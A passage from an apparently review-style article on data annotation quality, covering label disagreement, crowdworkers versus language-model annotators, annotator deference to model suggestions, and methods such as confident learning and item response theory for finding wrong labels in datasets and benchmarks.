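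The Dawid-Skene model also assumes that annotators make errors independently, given the true label. Language models used as annotators often violate this assumption. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Dawid-Skene was right on 70.7% of items from one language-inference dataset, against 72.0% for a majority vote. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Human annotators who misunderstand the guidelines in the same way would also violate the assumption.

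Few dataset makers have had to worry about this. Klie and colleagues found only two papers that used the Dawid-Skene model.

### How much agreement to require

A dataset maker can also use the votes to decide which examples to keep. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues describe their attempt to rebuild ImageNet, which Paullada and colleagues recount in their survey. Recht's team collected photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and asked at least ten crowdworkers per image whether it showed the intended object. The share who said yes is the image's *selection frequency*. The team drew three test sets of 10,000 images each from this pool, then removed incorrect images by hand. They ran existing models on each set and compared the scores with those on the original validation set.

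| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies of the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest in each category | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule moved the scores by about 14 points, roughly the range across nearly all the neural networks tested. An accuracy figure therefore depends heavily on how much agreement the dataset maker required. Comparisons between models were much more reliable, because the models ranked in almost the same order on the matched set as on the original.

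Recht and colleagues attributed the 11.8-point drop on the matched set to models failing on slightly harder images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argue that much of the drop came from the matching. With only ten votes per image, a confusing picture will sometimes get eight by luck. ImageNet's makers had already removed most confusing pictures, but the new Flickr pool still had many. A Flickr image with eight votes was therefore more likely to have got them by luck than an ImageNet image with eight.

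Engstrom and colleagues compare this to tossing a pile of fair coins and a pile of two-headed coins ten times each. A few of the fair coins will come up heads every time and look two-headed. The team showed each image to 40 workers and found an average selection frequency of 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, so the two sets had not matched. After correcting for the bias, they estimate that 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point accuracy drop remain unexplained.

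Their correction supports the larger point about agreement, since a modest difference in selection frequency accounted for most of the drop. Wrong labels also explain some of the apparent difficulty. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) reports that when people relabeled the matched-set images that all 66 tested classifiers got wrong, they found that 67% had been mislabeled.

### Error to remove or variation to keep?

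Settling disagreement by vote makes sense if each example has one right label and disagreement is just noise. Since at least 2015, a growing number of researchers have argued that this assumption is often false. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity in the example. Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski tested the idea on entailment (language inference). According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), they found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings and that noise alone couldn't explain it. In 2022, Barbara Plank named the legitimate part of disagreement *human label variation*.

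The inference result matters because many researchers had regarded that task as objective. A later dataset, ChaosNLI, has labels from many annotators for each example and shows that the variation is widespread, according to *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026). Persistent disagreement rules out random slips as the cause, but it doesn't rule out ambiguous instructions. If half the annotators read an instruction one way and half read it the other, they will keep disagreeing, however many annotators a researcher adds, until the instruction is made clearer.

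Researchers can see the same labels as errors or as legitimate differences between annotators. GoEmotions is a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments labeled with 28 emotion categories. Klie and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 30% of its labels are wrong. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) recommends it for studying label variation because it preserves each annotator's answer. If one reader sees a comment as angry and another sees it as amused, one of them must be wrong on the first view, but both may be right on the second.

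Asking annotators for their reasons can help separate errors from legitimate disagreement. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, define an annotation error as a label assigned for an invalid reason, such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. For VariErr, an inference dataset, annotators wrote an explanation with each label so that others could judge whether the reason was valid. Collecting explanations costs more, and judging them requires another round of human annotation.

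Recent work has found that much disagreement depends on who is labeling. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides variation in labels among difficult items, annotators' individual tendencies, and pairs of annotators who consistently agree or disagree. In its case study, stable differences between annotators mattered more than would be expected if some items were simply ambiguous. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that VariErr's annotators also differ in how often they use each label. These findings are good evidence that the disagreement isn't random noise, but weaker evidence that the differences are legitimate, because someone who misunderstood the guidelines from the start would look just as consistent.

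Handling disagreement has become more important with preference data for language models. Zhang and colleagues, cited by Xu and colleagues, found disagreement in more than 30% of the examples in two such datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and attributed fewer than a quarter of those cases to pure annotation error. Annotators may also disagree because one wants a short answer and another a thorough one. Yet the major public preference datasets have either one annotator per example or one combined label, so a model trained on them gets the same reward for picking one answer over the other whether annotators were unanimous or nearly split.

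Xu and colleagues go further and argue that dataset makers should preserve variation even where it doesn't improve a model, because it represents the plurality of human values. Their position paper has no new experiments, and experiments couldn't settle this moral claim anyway. The claim is much more persuasive for preferences than for dog breeds, because no record could show that someone was wrong to prefer the shorter answer, whereas a breeder's records could show that a photograph's label is wrong.

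### Who the annotators are

Disagreement about toxic language is harder to classify. *What Majority Labels Hide*, a paper about detecting sexism in several Arabic dialects, cites earlier research in which annotators' beliefs and identities shaped what they considered offensive. Some of this disagreement comes from different values, but some may come from different knowledge. A member of a group may recognize an insult that outsiders miss, in which case the minority label is correct.

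Under a majority vote, hiring more annotators from the same pool reduces the effect of random slips, but it also makes a minority's judgment less likely to determine the label. Suppose 20% of potential annotators recognize a comment as an insult. A randomly chosen panel of three will label it toxic about 10% of the time, and a panel of five only about 6%.

Xu and colleagues suggest treating annotation like an opinion survey, in which dataset makers define the population they want to represent and recruit annotators to match it. They cite a 2023 project by Aroyo and co-workers that deliberately hired a wide range of people to rate the safety of AI systems. But demographic quotas have limits. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* cites earlier work warning that differences between individuals do not reduce to differences between groups, so one woman's label can't stand in for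 what women think. Outsiders often can't check whether annotators' backgrounds affected the labels. According to an analysis that Xu and colleagues cite, developers of major language models virtually stopped reporting those backgrounds after 2022.

### Training and scoring on the spread of labels

A model can learn from the full distribution of annotators' labels instead of only the majority label. Suppose 7 out of 10 annotators call a comment toxic, and let *q* be the probability the model gives to "toxic". Ordinary training on the majority label minimizes −log *q*, which keeps falling as *q* approaches 1, so it pushes the model toward certainty. Training on the distribution minimizes −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is lowest at *q* = 0.7. Another method, which *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) credits to Davani and co-workers, predicts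 each annotator's label separately and then combines the predictions.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* cites studies in which models trained on data that preserved annotators' disagreement better reflected the range of human interpretations. This is partly to be expected, since the models had trained on that range. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* cites results that are more useful: keeping annotator-level information improved calibration (how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right), and modeling disagreement improved performance on subjective tasks.

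Scoring has to change as well, because if the answer key has one label, a model that gives 0.7 to "toxic" and 0.3 to "harmless" gets no credit for the 0.3. Organizers of the Learning with Disagreements shared tasks compare the predicted distribution of labels with the distribution observed among annotators. One measure, the Manhattan distance, adds up the absolute differences for each label. If annotators split 0.7 toxic to 0.3 harmless and a model predicts 0.9 to 0.1, the distance is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4.

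Measuring disagreement reliably requires more annotators per example than most datasets have. If 70% of people would label a comment one way and 30% the other, three randomly chosen annotators will all agree 37% of the time, and the dataset will show no disagreement about that comment. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* addresses the bias that comes from estimating the spread of opinion from a few labels.

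Many systems must still give a single answer, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They point to courts, which issue one binding ruling by majority vote and publish the dissenting opinions with it. Dataset makers can similarly release each annotator's labels alongside the combined ones, which Klie and colleagues also recommend. This takes little extra work when the makers have already collected the individual labels. HelpSteer2 originally included only the average of its annotators' scores, but its makers have since added the individual scores.

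## Who labels data now: crowdworkers, experts or language models?

For most of the past two decades, researchers who needed cheap labels went to Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. It grew to more than 500,000 workers in over 190 countries, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is shutting down Mechanical Turk after more than 20 years* (2026). Amazon closed the service to new customers from July 30, 2026, according to a notice on the Mechanical Turk website. It later said it would close the service permanently on September 30, in a notice quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*.

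People still label data, but more of them work through specialized companies. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* reports that AI handles more of the basic tasks, while these companies sell human judgment for training and testing models. TechSpot lists Scale AI, Mercor and Prolific among the competitors that drew business away from Amazon.

Some projects hire and train their own annotators. Volkov and colleagues did so for their ImageNet relabeling because crowd platforms require complete guidelines before work begins and make it hard to change them later. They also cite a finding that one expert's label is better than the average of ten crowd labels when categories are as hard to tell apart as similar species.

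Trained annotators are not necessarily experts, however. The seven people who relabeled ImageNet had no specialist knowledge of wildlife. They confirmed that a snake labeled "Saharan horned viper" was a sidewinder only by tracing the photograph to a biologist in Utah. All seven were European, and the team acknowledges that they may have missed nuances in categories such as "abaya".

### Models compared with people

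In 2023, researchers developed the case for using language models as annotators. In *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) gave ChatGPT, Mechanical Turk workers and trained political science students the same instructions for labeling 6,183 tweets and news articles. The tasks included judging a text's topic, its stance and whether it was relevant to content moderation. On average, ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate than the crowdworkers.

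"Accuracy" here means agreement with the students, measured only on texts where two students had agreed, so the score leaves out many of the hardest cases. ChatGPT was correct only 59% of the time on the yes-or-no task of judging whether tweets from 2023 were relevant, partly because the prompt had no examples of tweets about suspended users.

Gilardi and colleagues also found that two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time, or 97% with less randomness in its output. Two students agreed 79% of the time and two crowdworkers 56%. ChatGPT's higher agreement doesn't show that it was more reliable in the usual sense, because two runs of one model share its systematic errors, while two students' errors may differ.

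Other early studies had similar results. *A Survey of GPT-3 Family Large Language Models Including ChatGPT and GPT-4* (2023) reports that He et al. found GPT-3.5 beat crowdworkers on one of three tasks and matched them on the other two, and that Törnberg found GPT-4 outperformed human annotators on political tweets.

Models have done less well when compared with careful annotators. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), human annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.872, but with the larger models at 0.725 to 0.794 and with a small model at only 0.530. *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), which studies language that expresses judgments, concludes that researchers must check for every new task whether a model outperforms trained non-experts. Its human annotators were all non-native speakers of English, and the researchers often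 couldn't tell which words had prompted a label, so it was hard to establish who was wrong.

Training labels don't have to match the best human labels if a model can supply many more of them. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) tests this on hate speech from TikTok. It compares classifiers trained on about 25,000 labels from a GPT model, which cost $29, with classifiers trained on a smaller set of human labels, which cost $316. The GPT labels gave better results for three of the four language models used as starting points.

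The classifiers trained on model labels were more often highly confident when they were wrong, though. They made between 11% and 30% of their errors with confidence above 90%, compared with 2% to 14% for classifiers trained on human labels. When a second model, from the Qwen family, supplied the labels, the range was 21% to 39%. If a moderation team sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers, the reviewers will never see these errors.

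### GPT-4o and the ImageNet annotators

In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with trained annotators on hard photographs. The annotators had already relabeled 31,250 ImageNet images and rejected the original label on 2,972 of them. GPT-4o gave a valid answer that differed from the annotators' on roughly 1,500 of those 2,972 images.

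The annotators then looked at the disputed images again. For each one, they saw GPT-4o's answer, their team's earlier label, the original ImageNet label and another vision model's prediction, in random order and without being told the source of each. They adopted GPT-4o's answer, alone or combined with the earlier label, for 52.6% of the images they had first given a single label and 49.5% of those they had given several.

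That is a high rate of correction for people who had trained for the task and could consult one another. But the disputed images make up only about 5% of those relabeled, and people had already disagreed about them, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. Because the sources were hidden, the annotators couldn't defer to GPT-4o's reputation, but a plausible suggestion could still have persuaded them. Some of the changes may also have come from looking a second time, since nobody reviewed the images without seeing GPT-4o's answer.

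Volkov and colleagues conclude from this case study that people and models together outperform either alone, and they now show annotators answers from such models when checking the full relabeling. The conclusion is plausible, but the case study can't establish it, because the labels that people chose with the model's help were also the standard for judging which answers were right.

### What labels cost

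Language models are far cheaper per label, although the gap depends on the task and on how much human work researchers have to discard. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. The researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowdworkers but still paid them, which more than doubled the cost of each usable example. The local students who tested the task cost more than the crowdworkers' nominal price, but less than the crowdworkers' price once the discarded work was included.

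| Task | Annotators | Cost per 100 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets and news (Gilardi and colleagues) | Mechanical Turk workers | About $9 |
| | ChatGPT | Under $0.30 |
| Hate speech (*Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*) | People | About $8.30 |
| | GPT model | About $0.12 |
| Meaning of "they" (*Who is the Pronoun Pro?*) | Crowdworkers | $40.98, or $93.33 if usable |
| | Students | $68.75 |

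The pronoun researchers don't give a cost for their language models because the price a company charges for access differs from the cost of running the model. Running the models on a university's own computers would have cost them more than they paid for access. Access prices also exclude the cost of the human labels needed to check the model's labels.

### Why model labels fail together

A majority vote corrects mistakes only if annotators make them independently. If a researcher has one model label the same data three times and it mislabels the same examples each time, the majority labels for those examples will also be wrong.

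Using different models helps less than one might hope because their errors are also correlated, as Hossain and colleagues found. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) report another sign of this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*. They had GPT-4, Llama and groups of crowdworkers label themes in conversations about Covid-19, and measured agreement with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when an annotator misses labels or adds extra ones. The two models matched each other at 0.62, but GPT-4 matched the crowd at only 0.47 and Llama at 0.44. The crowd could have been wrong, but a researcher who took the models' agreement as confirmation would have missed their disagreement with the crowd.

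Labels from different language models can also lead to different kinds of errors. On the TikTok posts, classifiers trained on GPT labels had about the same balance of false alarms and misses as those trained on human labels. The Qwen labels led to more false alarms, especially on topics where people used many metaphors. A researcher studying which topics attract hate speech could therefore reach different conclusions depending on which model labeled the data.

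The wording of the prompt also affects a language model's labels. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) cites earlier work in which small changes to a prompt shifted the labels, and other work in which models relied on superficial cues when judging sarcasm and hate speech. Schroeder and colleagues cite evidence that even the order of the answer options can matter. A crowdworker who misreads the instructions affects only the examples that person labels, whereas a badly worded prompt can affect the whole dataset.

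### Annotators who defer to a suggestion

One possible safeguard is to have a person review each label. Schroeder and colleagues tested this with 410 crowdworkers in an experiment whose plan they had registered in advance. Five people labeled each of 200 excerpts from the Covid-19 conversations. Some workers saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text marked as coming from AI, or already highlighted on the screen.

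When annotators worked without GPT-4's suggestions, the labels chosen by a majority overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. With suggestions, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%. All five annotators also agreed much more often when the labels were already highlighted, which would ordinarily be taken as a sign of better quality. Annotators took 54 seconds per excerpt without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate them.

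When Schroeder and colleagues used the assisted labels as the answer key, GPT-4's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.79, though its answers had not changed. The suggestions also changed what the conversations seemed to show, raising the number of excerpts labeled as people basing vaccine decisions on data from 4 to 19.

Model suggestions can sway experts as well. In *The LLM Effect* (2024), expert annotators' agreement with a model rose from 43.9% to 71.5% when they could see its suggestions. By contrast, *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (2021) found that students corrected many wrong suggestions and accepted about 70% of all suggestions throughout the task. The steady acceptance rate shows that they hadn't stopped checking, but not how many of the accepted labels they would have chosen on their own.

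Deferring to a model's suggestions is less harmful when the suggestions are good, and current models are better than GPT-4. It is most harmful in a test set, because the answer key then favors the model that made the suggestions. It also makes claims about saving time harder to judge. The Mandarin project took 24 hours with a model's help, against an estimated 69 without it, and its reviewers averaged three minutes per file. If they accepted doubtful labels too readily, some of the time saved came from less careful checking.

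### Crowdworkers who use chatbots

Dataset makers who hire crowdworkers may receive model-generated labels without asking for them. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize medical abstracts and estimated that the workers used a language model for 33% to 46% of the summaries. TechSpot reported that 46% of all workers on the platform used language models, but the study did not measure that share.

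Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, repeated the summarization task on Prolific and estimated that about a third of the summaries were model-written. In a second experiment, the estimate fell from 27.6% to 15.9% when they asked workers not to use a model and presented the abstract as an image. The summaries they classified as model-written kept more of the essential keywords but were also more alike. Such summaries might suit a dataset maker who only wants good ones, but they would mislead anyone studying how people summarize.

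Crowdworkers' use of language models varies widely by platform. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same survey with about 50 people each on Prolific and Mechanical Turk. They flagged under 10% of the Prolific participants and over 80% of the Mechanical Turk participants for using a language model. They inferred this mainly from signs such as pasted text and could not confirm individual cases, but detection errors alone are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

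The most direct evidence suggests that the problem is rare on Prolific. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched 712,930 Prolific submissions to chat histories donated by 408 workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. Of these workers, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but only 1% of the submissions involved it. Most of the workers also used other AI services, which the histories don't cover, so their true rate of AI use could be higher. The earlier estimate of a third came from a single task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the two results are compatible.

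Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, which Prolific's optional detector doesn't screen. They also found that 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, so one such person could badly affect a dataset by labeling much of it. Capping each worker's share, as Gilardi and colleagues did at 20%, reduces that risk.

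The risk of rejection does little to deter crowdworkers from using AI. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, including all 60 that had a recorded payment decision and came from tasks whose instructions clearly prohibited AI. Some researchers also knowingly keep such answers. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowdworkers had noticed model-written responses, and 13.6% of those 44 had included some in their data without marking them.

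### Pay and working conditions

In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes turning to Mechanical Turk in 2015 after a serious illness and relying on it as a full-time job. Kauffman writes that the work was typically underpaid and that many workers were caregivers, single parents or people with disabilities who had few alternatives. According to TechSpot, workers also had little bargaining power in payment disputes. These problems are reasons to improve working conditions even if the labels don't get better.

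The effect of pay on the labels is less clear. Xu and Malkin paid $1.25 for the five-minute survey on both platforms, so pay for that task can't explain why so many more people on Mechanical Turk appeared to use a chatbot. The platforms attract different people and differ in the other work they offer. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on better-paid submissions, even after adjusting for duration, but better-paid tasks may also be harder. Neither team randomly assigned pay rates, so their results can't show whether paying more would produce better labels.

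The evidence against treating annotators as interchangeable is stronger. Paullada and colleagues argue that crowd platforms are designed to treat them this way, even though labeling involves interpretation. They cite studies in which different groups of annotators judged the same material differently. If the groups differ, replacing one with another changes the dataset. The meta-study by Bayerl and Paul suggests that training also matters, but a platform that assigns each task to whoever is available gives dataset makers little reason to train annotators.

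Volkov and colleagues took the opposite approach. They matched annotators to familiar subjects where possible, and their team included dog enthusiasts and car buffs. They also gave annotators individual feedback throughout. Their labels are probably much better than the originals, but the annotators also had new category definitions and suggestions from models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better working conditions.

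## How are wrong labels found?

Few dataset makers have the resources to relabel everything, as Volkov and colleagues did with ImageNet's validation images, so most audits begin with a program that ranks examples by how likely their labels seem to be wrong. People then check the highest-ranked examples.

*Precision* and *recall* measure how well such a program works. Precision is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, and recall is the share of all wrong labels that the program flags. Precision is easy to measure because reviewers check the flagged examples anyway, but measuring recall is harder because someone also has to find the errors the program missed.

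### Confident learning

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a way to find wrong labels using only the given labels and a model's predicted probabilities for each example.

1. Get *out-of-sample* probabilities. Split the data into four parts, train a model on three of them and apply it to the fourth. Repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that did not train on it. A model that had trained on a wrong label might simply have memorized it.
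2. Set a confidence threshold for each class. The threshold for "cat" is the average probability of "cat" among the images labeled cat.
3. Build a table of given labels against likely true labels. An image labeled dog goes in the "likely cat" column if its probability of cat reaches the cat threshold. If several classes reach their thresholds, use the most probable one. If none does, leave the image out.
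4. Scale up each row to the full number of examples with that given label. This gives an estimate of how many labels are wrong.
5. Rank the examples by the probability of the given label minus that of the most probable alternative. Flag the lowest ones, up to the estimated number of errors.

Suppose an image labeled dog has probability 0.70 for cat and 0.20 for dog, and the cat threshold is 0.65. The image counts as a likely cat because 0.70 is above the threshold. Its ranking score is 0.20 − 0.70 = −0.50, which puts it high on the list of likely label errors. If the model were usually more confident about cats and the threshold were 0.80, the image would not count as a likely cat. A simpler rule that flags every image whose most probable class differs from its label would flag this image in both cases.

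The finished table might look like this:

| | Likely dog | Likely cat | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Labeled dog** (1,000 images) | 850 | 50 | 100 |
| **Labeled cat** (1,000 images) | 20 | 780 | 200 |

Of the 900 dog-labeled images in the table, 50 are likely cats, so the estimate for all 1,000 is 1,000 × 50/900, or about 56 wrong labels. For the cat-labeled images it is 1,000 × 20/800 = 25. The auditor would then review the 81 most suspicious images.

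Large off-diagonal counts can also point to a fault in the categories. In ImageNet's training set, Northcutt and colleagues counted 645 images labeled "projectile" as likely missiles and 539 labeled "tub" as likely bathtubs. "Maillot", a kind of swimsuit, appears twice in the category list. When two categories mean the same thing, relabeling individual images won't fix the problem.

To test the method, the team changed 20% of the training labels in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. The method detected the wrong labels with 67% to 70% precision and 86% to 88% recall, depending on how the changes were spread over the categories.

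Precision on natural errors varies much more. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets and showed each flagged example to five Mechanical Turk workers. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, including 15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 90% for the sound clips in AudioSet. MNIST's low figure is expected because most flags will be false alarms when a dataset has few errors to find.

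### Errors that depend on the example

Confident learning rests on the assumption that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class:

P(given label | true class, example) = P(given label | true class)

This assumption allows leopards to be mislabeled as jaguars more often than as bathtubs. But it requires every leopard to have the same chance of being mislabeled as a jaguar, whether the photograph is a sharp close-up or a blur at dusk. Under this assumption, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang prove that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others, provided that the model's errors stay within certain limits and most labels in each class are right. Their CIFAR-10 test met the assumption because they changed labels at random within each class.

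Real annotators make more mistakes on confusing pictures. In *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2020), Chen, Ye and colleagues statistically tested the assumption that the chance of a labeling error depends only on the true class, and concluded that errors in real datasets are unlikely to satisfy it. Pictures that confuse people often confuse the model too, which makes their wrong labels harder to find. If a blurred leopard is labeled "jaguar", the model may give "leopard" a probability below the threshold for flagging an error, and the error goes unnoticed.

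False alarms have a similar cause. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found that the method had flagged a correctly labeled photograph of an airplane because it showed the runway from inside the cockpit. The method also flagged a picture of a sewing machine that was cropped to a small part of the machine. In movie and product reviews, sarcasm causes false alarms. One Amazon customer gave an album one star with the comment "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b", and a simple word-based classifier classified it as a five-star review.

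The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that methods for picking out correctly labeled examples can do considerably worse when the chance of a wrong label depends on the example. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that the label errors confident learning identified in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognized.

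Consistent mistakes are even harder to find. If annotators had labeled nearly every sidewinder "horned viper", a model trained on those labels would do the same, so comparing its predictions with the labels would not reveal the mistakes.

### Training dynamics and influence functions

Some methods look for wrong labels by tracking a model during training. Neural networks tend to learn patterns shared by many examples first and memorize exceptions later, so a mislabeled example tends to keep a low score for its given label through much of training. In 2020 Geoff Pleiss and colleagues measured this by taking the score for the given label minus the highest score for any other label, averaged over training. To decide how low an average was suspicious, they added examples with deliberately wrong labels and calculated the averages for those.

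Removing 17% of the training images this way from WebVision50, a set of web photographs in 50 categories, lowered test error by 1.6 percentage points. Some of the removed images may have had correct labels, because an unusual picture with a correct label is also slow to learn.

*Influence functions* estimate, without retraining the model, how its predictions would change if one training example had slightly less weight. They use the first and second derivatives of the training loss. To look for label errors, one can measure how much each example influences the model's prediction for that same example. This influence is large when nothing else in the dataset supports the label, so the model fits the label only because it trained on that example. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang tried this in 2017 on a set of emails after flipping 10% of the "spam" and "not spam" labels. Checking emails in order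 of influence uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking them at random or in order of training loss. The flips were random, though, which makes them easier to find than human mistakes.

Both approaches require the auditor to train a model on the labels being checked. Language-model benchmarks often have only a few hundred or a few thousand questions, which is too few to train on, but dozens of existing models have already answered them.

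### Item response theory

Exam designers have long used the pattern of right and wrong answers to find bad questions. In *item response theory*, the chance of a right answer depends on the test taker's ability, θ, and on properties of the question. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the only such property is difficulty, *b*:

P(right) = σ(θ − b)

Here the function σ turns any number into a probability. Under this model, greater ability raises the chance of success on every question, so results on any two questions should correlate positively across test takers. A wrong answer key reverses this pattern, because better language models are more likely to give the true answer, which the scoring program then marks wrong.

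Benchmark results are commonly reported as a single average score. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) prove that if this average captures everything the answers reveal about a model's ability, then the Rasch model must hold and correlations between questions can't be negative. They therefore flagged the questions that correlated worst with the others. Reviewers, including doctors and a Thai speaker where the subject required it, checked the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark where this worked best, 84% of the 50 were flawed. Stanford HAI's announcement, *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025), overstates the result by giving 84% as the precision across all nine.

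Many of the flaws lay outside the answer key. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a question about the price of popsicles and ice cream bars has the answer 7, but the scoring program rejected "$7.00". A question in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, asked for a harmful stereotype of a South Asian woman, using the slang word "bird" for her. Models that took the word literally and wrote about birds got better safety scores.

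Truong and colleagues acknowledge that a negative correlation can also come from a good question that tests a different skill from the rest. The method also needs a lot of data, and they recommend using answers from 60 to 80 models made by at least ten organizations. Sanmi Koyejo, one of the researchers, told Stanford HAI that benchmark developers had mixed reactions. Most agreed that better measurement was needed, he said, but they were often reluctant to commit to continuous upkeep.

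In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) use a version with four properties for each question:

P(match with key) = c + (d − c) σ(a(θ − b))

The lower limit *c* allows for guessing, and *a* sets how steeply the chance changes with ability. The upper limit *d* is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key. For a sound question, *d* should be close to 1. Land and Bikel fit the formula to each question twice, once with *d* fixed at 1 and once at 0. With *d* at 0, stronger models are less likely to match the key, so the question is suspect if that version fits the answers better.

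They applied this to answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks, and 95% of the 200 labels ranked most suspect were wrong. In one case, the answer marked correct for a question about business etiquette in Japan was that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. A much simpler ranking, by how many of the ten best models disagreed with the answer key, reached 91.5%. So most of the useful signal is disagreement between strong models and the key, and the formula adds a little.

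The 95% is probably too high, because GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, decided which labels were wrong, rather than a person. It did so after weighing the judgments of several strong models. If strong models make the same mistake about a question, that mistake would both put the question on the list and confirm its label as wrong.

Land and Bikel's figures also allow a rough estimate of recall. About 710 of the 874 flagged questions (81%) were wrong or debatable, compared with about 550 of the roughly 18,300 others (3%), so the method caught a little over half of the wrong or debatable questions.

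### When every model rejects the key

Item response theory can't help identify wrong labels when all models give the same answer, so Land and Bikel set aside 1,685 such questions. But if that shared answer differs from the key, it is a strong sign that the key may be wrong. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this in a preprint dated December 1, 2026. They ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions.

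On 69 questions, all twelve models chose the same answer, and it differed from the answer key. The key was wrong for 63 of them, and six remained unresolved. One question asked what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system from China. The key's answer was that both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumption as the import subtracts from net exports.

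Precision was therefore at least 63/69, or 91%, and would be 100% if the six unresolved keys also proved wrong. The models' shared answer was right in 61 of the 63 cases. In one of the other two, no option was fully correct, and in the other, experts chose a different option. Replacing the key with the models' answer would have been a mistake in those two cases, even though the key was wrong.

Yue and Vance measured recall on errors that people had found separately, since the method had caught all of the 63 errors by definition. Experts had already reviewed part of MMLU for MMLU-Redux, a corrected version introduced in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), and had corrected the keys to 85 of the 5,406 questions. The twelve models unanimously disagreed with 34 of those 85 original keys, so recall was 40%. An auditor who relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51 errors.

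Even 40% may be optimistic. If the MMLU-Redux experts tended to overlook the same subtle errors that models overlook, those errors are missing from the 85.

This method misses an error if even one of the twelve models disagrees with the others. That model may be wrong, or its training data may have included the question and its wrong answer. *Are We Done with MMLU?* reports that models sometimes matched wrong answer keys, and suggests memorization as a possible reason. An auditor could instead require only ten of the twelve models to agree, which would catch more errors but raise more false alarms.

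A question that models miss is also more likely to be faulty if they choose the same answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Usually the answer key was right and the question was just difficult. But on seven questions, at least 36 models picked the same wrong option, and six of those seven were faulty. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every multiple-choice statistics question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong keys. The other questions were hard, or depended on an image or an earlier question that the models had not received.

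### Why agreement is not proof

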